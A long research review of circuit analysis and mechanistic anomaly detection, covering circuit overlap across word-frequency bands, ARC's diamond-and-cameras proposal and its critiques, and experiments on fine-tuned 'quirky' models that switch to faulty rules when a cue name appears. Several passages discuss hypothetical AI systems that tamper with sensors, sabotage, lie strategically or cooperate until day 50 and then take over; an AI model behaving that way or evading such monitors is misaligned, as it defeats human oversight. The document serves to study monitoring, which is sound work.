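Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether circuits with different parts do different things. Their main task was copying. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each word appears in the training text of Pythia, a family of open language models. A fifth condition mixed the bands, choosing common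 words more often. The copying rule was the same in all five conditions.

The researchers found each circuit with a search that tests one connection at a time. The search replaces the connection's value with its value from a prompt that lacks the repetition, and discards the connection if the model's output barely changes. They ran the search three times for each condition, with fresh words each time, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band, and removing the circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero.

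The table gives the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number of distinct connections in either. The last two columns come from a transfer test. The researchers started with the core of connections found in all five conditions, added the connections they classed as specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

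| Parameters | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped less than circuits from the same band, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, rare words also had larger circuits. Under the structural rule, the models would therefore seem to copy rare and common words differently. But the connections classed as specific to one band helped the other bands almost as much as their own. These gains equal the whole accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits, so the connections classed as specific seem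 to include some that several bands share. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of that gap.

The small advantage on a circuit's own band disappeared when the researchers set discarded connections to zero instead of replacing them with values from the altered prompt. This is only weak evidence that the advantage was an artefact, because zeroing the connections left the three largest models with almost no accuracy to compare.

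They also copied the model's running state at the last word from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the model gave the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps inside a band. However, these swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the state may already contain the answer, so two quite different ways of reaching that answer could pass the same test.

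To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. If the prompt began with one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. If it began with the other, the model had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling the later attention heads broke copying but not table lookup, and disabling the later MLPs broke table lookup but not copying. In these six, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule didn't improve performance on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but it might miss subtler differences in a large pretrained model.

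Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. The circuits again transferred broadly between frequency bands, but those for rare words were no longer consistently larger. On the copying task, they did find one real effect of frequency. The models reached their final answer later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. A sensitive monitor could detect this delay, but the four larger models were at least 92.9% accurate on every band.

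### False alarms from structure

For the largest Pythia model, a monitor that measured the share of connections found in only one of two circuits would report 0.615 for two samples from the same band and 0.634 for samples from different bands. An operator who expected a value near zero without a shift would get an alarm on every batch. Running the search repeatedly on reference data would show the normal variation, but with enough repeats the monitor could still detect the 0.019 gap, which makes almost no difference to how the circuits perform.

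*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* claims the opposite, that distribution shift does cause rerouting. The paper proves that networks can reach the same result through different circuits, but not that ordinary shifts make them do so. Its stronger evidence is the correlation between its Circuit Alignment Score and accuracy on new styles of picture. That correlation could come from real rerouting, or from the circuit search finding less repeatable circuits in models that handle a style badly.

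Both results could be right for the shifts studied, since word frequency hardly affected accuracy in the larger models and a new style of picture often does. To test this, researchers could find the circuit for dogs several times in photographs and several times in sketches, then run both kinds of circuit on sketches of dogs and other animals. If the photograph circuits did as well as the sketch circuits, the difference in structure would be harmless. If they did worse, mainly in models that lose accuracy on sketches, the rerouting would be real and would matter.

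### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* comes close to that experiment. It took circuits found in ordinary photographs and ran them on shifted images of the same classes. On one shifted set, the circuits reached 93% accuracy and the whole network 20%; on another, 94% and 7%. These results don't establish that forcing the network to use its familiar mechanism improves its accuracy, because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would therefore get a perfect score.

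The paper's main contribution is a way to make the search itself more stable. It deletes each example image with probability p, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the searches include it often enough to clear a threshold τ, and certified as outside it if they exclude it that often. The method leaves out any component that meets neither condition. With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same after any r additions, removals or replacements in the example set, where

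r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The standard settings for images are τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. They give 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one image. Raising p to 0.99 would cover 59 changes, but each search would use only about 1% of the examples.

Leaving out the unstable components also made the circuits smaller. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the uncertified one, with the same accuracy. A monitor that used certified circuits as its reference could avoid some false alarms caused by the choice of examples. But the guarantee only covers a few edits to the example set, and a distribution shift can replace every example in it.

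### Many valid circuits

A stable search can still return one of many equally good answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

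The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

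The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, so models that have to use their parts efficiently may also have fewer interpretations. Still, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

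Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each can be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Having several explanations need not be a problem for a monitor either, if it uses one circuit chosen in advance and takes the same measurements on every input. If it instead searches for a new circuit in each batch, it may find a different valid circuit even when the computation hasn't changed.

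A circuit fixed in advance may be incomplete. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested a published circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. They ran a million combinations of an ordinary prompt and an altered one that supplied the values for everything outside the circuit. They then compared the circuit's predictions with the full model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

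Their test was harsher than the original because the altered prompts could also change the object and the place. Even so, a published circuit for choosing a later year held up much better, with a worst case of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. If a monitor flagged every input where the indirect object circuit failed to reproduce the model's output, those inputs could include an ordinary sentence about a necklace.

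### Swaps that succeed for the wrong reason

Comparing causal roles avoids the problem of interchangeable parts. *Causal Abstraction (2023)* formalises this comparison. A network matches an algorithm if the two have the same counterfactual behaviour, meaning that for every pair of inputs, copying an intermediate value from one run to the other changes the network's output in the same way as the algorithm's. Two computations then have the same mechanism if they match the same algorithm.

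The test requires a mapping from activations to the algorithm's variables, and the test becomes meaningless if that mapping is too flexible. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)*, if nothing restricts the mapping, every neural network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma (2025)* shows that this is also a practical problem, since researchers can train complex mappings that match algorithms to networks that cannot do the task.

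Simple mappings can mislead as well. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the verb is "is" or "are". To illustrate with invented values, suppose the pair (gender, grammatical number) is (−3, −1) for "the man" and (3, −1) for "the woman", and the model outputs "are" when the second value is positive. An experimenter treats the diagonal between these two directions as a single variable and copies its value from "the woman" to "the man". This adds 3 to both values and gives (0, 2), so the verb changes to "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model does not use the gender neuron.

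In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, Sutter and colleagues found that a standard method for training such mappings produces false features of this kind. They conclude that matching behaviour under swaps is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Huang and colleagues trained the directions for their counterfactual simulation in a similar way, but their method's success at predicting wrong answers doesn't depend on whether the model normally uses those directions.

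### Prediction without a causal role

In the parentheses experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, heads that tracked nesting were a good sign that a model would apply the nesting rule to new strings, even when the heads worked against that rule. Of the two- and three-layer models with a head that tracked nesting on familiar strings, 96% applied the rule to most new strings. About a third of the models that did so had no such head. A causal criterion for sameness would separate the heads that worked against the nesting rule from another type that supported it, even though both types predict the same behaviour.

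The number of layers and other training settings predicted better than the heads for models left out of the analysis, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.85. When the researchers left out every model with a particular combination of settings, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the heads. The model's internals were therefore most useful when there was no record of similar models.

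The researchers found a similar pattern in 79 language models that turned statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front and leave "doesn't" where it is. Of the models that usually got this right, 85% had an early attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary. Of all the models with such a head, 76% usually got it right. Disabling the head changed almost nothing. A monitor could use a sign like this, but finding that disabling the head had no effect would not show that the head had stopped predicting success, and a correct prediction would not show what to repair.

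### How fine the comparison should be

Any rule for deciding whether two computations count as the same mechanism must also set a level of detail. If the rule requires identical activations, every input involves a new mechanism, because no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. If the rule treats all next-token prediction as one mechanism, no input to a language model involves a new one.

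Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 gives 10,000 possible ordered pairs. If the reference set has 1,000 random sums, about 90% of new sums will be absent from it. Grouping sums by whether each column produces a carry leaves only four groups, and the reference set will almost certainly contain them all. If the reference set had no sums with carries, this grouping would flag the first sum that had one, but a single group for "addition" would not.

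Setting the threshold from held-out reference inputs does not fix a grouping that is too fine or too coarse. If the monitor scores each exact sum 1 when it is new and 0 otherwise, most held-out reference sums also score 1, so the monitor does not flag a new sum as unusual. If the monitor puts everything in a single group, every input scores 0 and it flags nothing.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats sameness as a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they tie each explanation to a chosen level of abstraction. They estimate equivalence by altering parts of each network that do not affect the task, then checking whether the resulting families of networks can be told apart by their representations. They built 600 transformers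 that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using four algorithms based on sorting and two based on counting. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. An operator could reasonably count the four sorting algorithms as one mechanism or as four.

The grain of analysis also affects how good a circuit looks. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core of connections common to all five conditions, both alone and with every other outgoing connection of the components involved. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher in the second, coarser test, which made the core seem nearly complete and hid the many interchangeable routes between components.

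A grouping of inputs is useful for predicting failures if it separates inputs the model gets right from inputs it gets wrong and ignores other differences. Grouping by word frequency fails this test for the larger Pythia models, but grouping sums by whether they need a carry could pass it for a model that adds correctly only when there is nothing to carry. An operator can check a grouping on reference inputs with known answers, but only for the kinds of error that occur there. If every carry in the reference set came from the ones column, the model might get every reference sum in a "sums with a carry" group right, even though the group also includes sums with a carry from the tens column, which the model never learned to handle.

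## Unusual reasons: how mechanistic anomaly detection defines an anomaly

In mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), an operator explains why a model shows some behaviour on a trusted set, then checks whether the same explanation accounts for that behaviour on a new input. Paul Christiano of ARC proposed this in 2022 to solve a problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model may have inferred something important about the world that its output does not reveal.

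### The diamond and the cameras

In Christiano's example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. An operator could use these predictions to choose a security plan that leaves the diamond on camera. But the predicted images are the same whether the plan keeps the diamond safe or lets a thief take it and fake the picture. Mark Xu explained on AXRP that the diamond stands for people who are alive and well.

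The trusted set consists of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and was really there. Its appearance is a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image, cameras at different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Christiano wants to know how the model's weights, applied to these inputs, produce the pattern. If the model simulates physics, the answer may be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so successive frames look alike. Explaining the pattern by saying that the developers trained the model to match reality doesn't help here, because a well-trained model predicts faked pictures accurately too.

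Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The arrangement of atoms has changed, so the usual explanation no longer applies. That explanation also fails if the thief tampers with the cameras, since light from the diamond then no longer determines what they show. The operator only needs a way to tell that the usual explanation has failed, not a list of possible tricks.

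### Outliers in how the model handles an input

In the general version, f(x) is a number that combines the model with some property of its output. For example, f(x) could be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 if it does not. On the trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the operator wants to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones.

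ARC is therefore looking for outliers in how f processes x*, not for inputs that are unusual in themselves. In Xu's example of an unusual input processed normally, a model uses the addition algorithm it learned in training to add two numbers larger than any in its training data.

Christiano also gives examples of ordinary text that a language model could produce for different reasons. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the fact, or because the model represents the character as not knowing it. If the first reason explains every trusted case, a case explained by the second is an anomaly, no matter how similar the stories look.

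### A rule for several reasons

A behaviour usually has more than one reason. Christiano starts with the simplest case, in which N separate reasons have probabilities p₁ to p_N. The operator does not need to know which of them are bad, only that the bad ones together account for less than a small share ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. A set S of reasons is plausibly good if

sum of p_k over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

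For a new input, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the behaviour. It flags the input if that set fails to explain the behaviour.

The table applies this rule with ε = 0.01 to two invented vaults. Tampering has a small share in both because even a carefully chosen trusted set may come from a distribution in which tampering is possible.

| Why the diamond appears safe | First vault | Second vault |
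|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 0.95 | 0.991 |
| The AI stops a thief | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| What the method flags | tampering | tampering and stopping a thief |

In the first vault, the two honest reasons add up to 0.995, which is above 0.99, so they form a plausibly good set. They do not explain tampering, so the method flags it. Without the stopped thieves, the total is only 0.955, so every plausibly good set includes them and the method lets those cases pass. In the second vault, the total without the stopped thieves is 0.996, so a plausibly good set can exclude them. The method flags successful defences there too, only because thieves rarely tried to break in while the operator was collecting trusted data.

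Changing ε does not fix the method's error on the second vault. With ε = 0.0045, a plausibly good set of reasons must explain at least 0.9955 of the behaviour. A set without tampering explains less than that, but a set without the stopped thieves explains enough, so the method accepts the tampering and flags the defence. When each input has a single reason, the method flags exactly those reasons whose share is at most ε. The good reason is rarer than the bad one in this vault, so any ε large enough to flag the tampering also flags the defence.

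The rule uses sets of reasons because several reasons can contribute to one output. Suppose two rare reasons each have a share of 0.006, and each account for half the effect in a new output. With ε = 0.01, a plausibly good set can leave out either reason but not both, so it always explains at least half the effect.

The result also depends on how finely the operator divides the reasons. If 1,000 reasons are equally common, each has a share of 0.001, and with ε = 0.01 the method flags every input. Christiano describes the same problem with a billion kinds of object permanence and an ε of one in a billion, but considers it manageable. The operator could make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner trusted set, or have the AI choose plans whose reasons follow the usual mix. He also says the operator must not be able to count individual cases as reasons, because a reason such as "this exact input"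 would always be rare enough to leave out, and the method would flag everything.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

An operator needs a precise notion of explanation to use the rule on a neural network. Christiano does not expect anyone to prove that a complex model's weights make diamonds stay where they are. ARC substitutes a heuristic argument for a proof. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by assuming that its parts are independent until someone points out a connection.

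ARC's *Competing with sampling* (Eric Neyman, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each input is 1 half the time, so each condition holds a quarter of the time. Treating the conditions as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for how often the circuit outputs 1. Accounting for the fact that both conditions use x₂ raises the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

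An operator can keep or drop parts of an argument of this kind. Dropping the remark about x₂ halves the estimate, which shows how much that part contributes. Christiano calls a selection of parts a sub-explanation. It is plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set, so the rule for vaults also applies here.

ARC also requires the estimate to come from the model's structure rather than its past outputs. Suppose an estimator knows nothing about a network's structure except an argument that its average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. Neyman would have the estimator answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the other inputs should behave like those 100. This requirement is meant for models that might behave well only on the inputs people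 test.

### Good behaviour for a new reason

The main objection to MAD is that it can raise false alarms over good behaviour, as in the second vault. Vaniver, commenting on ARC's post, argued that needing a new solution is the typical case. If an AI system designs the first safe cure for a cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with, so it cannot work for the normal reason.

Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but may *be* healthy for any reason. Xu makes the same distinction with an AI system that has always protected the diamond by building walls, until the devil appears and demands a game of chess for it. Winning at chess is probably a new mechanism, but the owner only wants the link between the diamond and its picture to be normal.

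AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, questioned whether a broader idea of "the same reasoning" could solve the problem. If the description is general enough, someone who learns chess still reasons the same way as before. But a system that has always been waiting for a chance to seize power would then also be reasoning the same way as before when it takes that chance.

### Two sensors and their common cause

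With only one sensor, MAD cannot separate the reasons the diamond is safe from the reasons it appears safe, because both lie on the same causal path. Christiano therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate normally agree because the diamond affects both, so MAD can use their agreement to pick out the diamond itself.

In Xu's example with a similar pair of sensors, the diamond is present in half the training cases, and each sensor is on in half. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 25% of cases, but both are on in 50% because they both respond to the diamond.

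For a new input on which both sensors are on, the operator looks for a sub-explanation that meets three conditions:

- It explains at least 1 − ε of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set.
- It explains why each sensor is on in the new case.
- It does not explain why they are on together.

If there is one, the method flags the input. A heuristic argument can explain both readings without explaining the pair, even though the pair follows logically from them, because the argument includes only the connections that someone has put into it. It can include the possibility that each sensor is on and still leave out the connection that makes them coincide.

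In a case of tampering, the sub-explanation can include that a thief may fake the camera image and that a thief may fake the weight, but leave out the link between the two. It still explains the trusted set almost as well, because a thief hardly ever faked both there. But it doesn't explain why the image and the weight agree in the new case, so the method flags that case.

By contrast, the method does not flag a clever defence as an anomaly, even though the defence is new. To explain either sensor's reading, the sub-explanation must include the facts that the defence kept the diamond safe and that a safe diamond turns the sensor on. It must also include the link from the diamond to the sensors' agreement, because that link explains nearly all the agreement on the trusted set, and so it explains the new agreement too.

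Xu also describes a version with five levers that cost a dollar each to pull. Pulling the first three builds a wall that stops the thief. The fourth turns on one sensor and the fifth the other. A search for the cheapest plan that turns on both sensors would select the last two levers, for $2, over the wall, for $3. Adding the two-sensor test should rule out the cheaper plan.

Filan pointed out that if a capable AI system sets out to fake both readings, the system is a common cause of them. Xu answered that a valid explanation would have to describe how the system interferes with each sensor, not just what result it was aiming for. Xu was unsure how to make this precise. Christiano had set the details aside in 2022 because they depend on how ARC ends up defining an explanation.

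### Matolcsi's criticism

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that the plan could work. Matolcsi tests the idea of a normal reason with an example in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, something that never happened in the trusted set. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's nanobots after they have grabbed the diamond, which falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this as a normal reason for the diamond being in place and still count camera tampering as abnormal.

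Others at ARC agreed that a plain comparison with the trusted set would flag cases like this, but they disagreed about how strange a case would have to be to be flagged. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only for more outlandish events. They couldn't settle the question because ARC had no working algorithm to test.

By then, ARC was using half-finished plans to explain its reply. If someone deletes half the steps of an honest plan, the thief may get the diamond, but the sensors will still agree that it is gone, whereas deleting half the steps of a tampering plan may leave the sensors disagreeing about whether the diamond is there. Matolcsi thought this clever but found cases where it fails. When a thief attacks the cameras as well as the diamond, an honest AI has to defend each camera. Deleting half of those defences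 makes the cameras disagree, so the test flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

The test can also miss tampering. If the AI hires someone to fake all the sensors, the plan may succeed or fail as a whole, so the sensors never disagree. ARC hoped to handle this by deleting parts of the explanation instead of steps of the plan, but Matolcsi could not see how that would work. An honest success also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and it is unclear what the sensors should show once the explanation no longer includes gravity.

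In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), Matolcsi also questions what an explanation may take for granted. An explanation of why a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" can take for granted that the names occur together in its data, because there is little more to explain. But if an explanation could also take for granted that the model behaves well whenever it is asked to, it would hide what MAD should detect.

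Christiano replied in 2026 that an explanation should assume only simple facts about the data and derive the rest from the model's computation. The fact about "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, but the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favors simple facts would not assume it. Christiano expects this approach to work but says ARC can test it only after learning to explain networks in simpler settings. In an earlier reply to Matolcsi, Jacob Hilton of ARC listed false positives in MAD among the most serious objections.

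### The same motive in training and in use

MAD could also fail by finding too little difference between good and bad behaviour. Filan imagined a system that makes the same plan every day, to cooperate until day 50 and then take over. Its developers train it only up to day 40. When it takes over, it is following the same plan as in training, so the reason for its behaviour seems not to have changed.

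Xu answers that the plan alone does not explain the system's good record. The system's code contains an instruction to take over, which never ran in training because the check for "before day 50" always came out true. The explanation has to include that fact. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer holds and the monitor should raise an alarm, even if nobody knows what the system will do next.

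In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano puts this in terms of sub-explanations. Suppose a model calculates each time whether to tell the truth or betray its operators, and on the trusted set the result is always to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that calculation with the constant "tell the truth" and still account for all the trusted behaviour. This sub-explanation cannot account for the model's first strategic lie, so the rule flags it.

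This reply makes the novelty problem worse, because any value that stayed constant in training can now cause an alarm. Xu gives the example of a model trained only on dates before 2023 that is then given a date in 2024. The change of year is harmless, but if the model's behaviour depends on the year, the change breaks the explanation just as day 50 does.

Xu therefore separates two versions of the task. In one, new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted set, and an operator can flag every new mechanism, inspect it and add the harmless ones to a list. Xu estimates that with a million trusted examples, the false alarm rate would be around one in a million. That estimate is reasonable for a single rare mechanism, but there may be many. Suppose 10,000 harmless mechanisms each occur once in a million inputs. A trusted set of a million examples will miss about 37% of them, and the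 missed ones will cause about 3,700 false alarms in the next million inputs if the operator does not update the list.

If the world changes, the operator also needs a way to recognise good behaviour that has a new cause. The two-sensor proposal tries to provide one. In 2023, Xu thought the most likely outcome was that neither version would work, but that if one did, the other probably would too.

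Matolcsi doubts that a suitable dividing line exists. A narrow definition of "the usual reasons" brings back the false alarms. Under a broad definition, a scheming model that betrays its operators is still doing whatever best serves its long-term power at that moment, as it always did. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, so the betrayal would not be entirely new. Under Christiano's rule, if sabotage makes up more than ε of the trusted behaviour, every plausibly good set must include some of it.

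### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since concentrated on how to find explanations in the first place. Its main goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, is to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. It has made the most progress on networks with random weights, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its methods for them.

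Neyman still gives MAD a part in the plan. Let M be the model and C a detector that outputs 1 when it judges M's output catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently capable model might fool C. ARC would therefore explain why C usually outputs 0 on the training data, and set A(x) = 1 whenever C outputs 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would then train M to minimise the average of

max{C(M(x)), A(x)}

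This is low only if C detects no problem and does so for the usual reason. Here, a model can be trained to avoid anomalies, which may also trigger an alarm.

No one has built A. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is an optional part of the agenda and mostly a low priority. Winer says the hope sounds sensible when stated informally, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He could not explain how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either, though many colleagues remained optimistic.

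Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he says ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. If ARC could fully explain a model, an operator might be able to predict when the model's accuracy will fall under distribution shift, for instance because it gives true answers only when it computes that it is in training.

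Such a prediction would not depend on whether the model's processing is familiar. An operator could ask for the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. That probability should rise when a model starts trying to take over, and there is no obvious reason for it to rise when a model stops a thief in a new way. But Christiano points out that it might not rise if the model could take over without leaving anything for investigators to find. To rule that out, ARC would have to refer to the causes of what people observe and not just to the observations, which is the problem the diamond and cameras were meant to illustrate.

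## Experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC has not built the detector it proposed, but other researchers have tested simpler ones that also aim to flag outputs a model produced for an unusual reason. To measure how well a detector works, they need to know the reason behind every test output, which nobody can determine for an ordinary large model. They therefore train a model to behave differently whenever the input contains a cue they chose, so they know which outputs the detector should flag. Researchers call a model altered this way a model organism.

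### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer two-choice questions. The model should answer correctly if the prompt names Alice, and follow a fixed rule that is often wrong if it names Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule makes the first digit of every sum one too high, so 12 + 14 comes to 36. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob checks whether it lies east of Greenwich. To judge whether a review is favourable, Bob looks for any of 2,000 positive words. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so looking for wrong answers won't always reveal when the model is using it.

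The researchers fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Their anomaly detector learned what was normal from a trusted set, the easiest quarter of questions with Alice in the prompt. It then had to separate Bob's cases from Alice's among the hardest quarter. Both groups were harder than anything in the trusted set, so a detector that only flagged difficult questions could not have told them apart.

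The detector used probes that predicted the model's answer from each layer. It measured the Mahalanobis distance between the probe outputs for a new prompt and those for trusted prompts. With the best probes, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across tasks. But every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed just by detecting the unfamiliar name.

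To prevent an unfamiliar name from identifying the faulty character, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for the accurate character and 16 for the faulty one. The trusted set used four of the accurate names, and the test used the other 12 along with 12 of the faulty names. On Mistral 7B, an open language model, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and often made it much worse on other tasks.

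### Activations and attribution scores

Johnston and Belrose, of the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a detector does better when it measures what the model uses rather than what it encodes. They compared two inputs to the detector, ordinary activations and estimates from attribution patching, the gradient-based method already described for the edges of a circuit. Here the method estimates how the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. If a head's output is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. The estimates for all the heads in a layer form a list, and the detector looks for unusual lists.

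The local outlier factor is one way to judge whether a list is unusual. It compares the density of trusted data around a new point with the density around that point's neighbours. A point that lies three times as far from its neighbours as they lie from theirs gets a score of about 3. The table shows AUROCs from Johnston and colleagues, who applied this rule to both kinds of measurement and combined the scores across layers.

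| Task | Mistral 7B, activations | Mistral 7B, attribution | Llama 3.1 8B, activations | Llama 3.1 8B, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
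| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Over these nine tasks, detectors that use activations averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, while those that use attribution scores averaged 0.84 and 0.71. Attribution was far better at detecting Bob's rule for sentence pairs on Mistral, but not on Llama. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of its new mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Johnston and colleagues likewise found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

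Some of the poor results have other explanations. Llama never properly learned to separate the two characters on hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. The science questions were also extremely imbalanced, since the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for city populations and reviews, and the best single-input detector still reached only 0.581 on city populations and 0.741 on reviews.

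The activation detector's good result for Mistral on modular addition is also suspect, because it separated the two sets of prompts almost perfectly even though the model had failed to learn Bob's behaviour. The detector must have picked up some other difference, perhaps that the model stored which group each name belonged to but did not use this in its answer.

The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would disagree. On Mistral's activations, the local outlier factor reached an AUROC of 0.841 when the answers matched and 0.807 when they differed. Mechanistic anomaly detection should work this way, since the reasons differ even when the answers match, but many of the answers it flags would then be correct.

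### Different detectors, similar mistakes

EleutherAI also tried a sparse autoencoder on Llama. One anomaly score was the number of autoencoder features active on a new input but never active on the trusted set. It averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. A normalizing flow fitted to the activations also scored 0.737 when combined with Mahalanobis distance.

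The SAE feature count and Mahalanobis distance detectors seem to rely on the same differences. Their results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. For attribution scores, the correlation was 0.60, so they carry some separate information, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

The two centroids, meaning the average activations for Alice's prompts and for Bob's, explained most of the pattern. EleutherAI divided the squared distance between them by the total variance of the activations:

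separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

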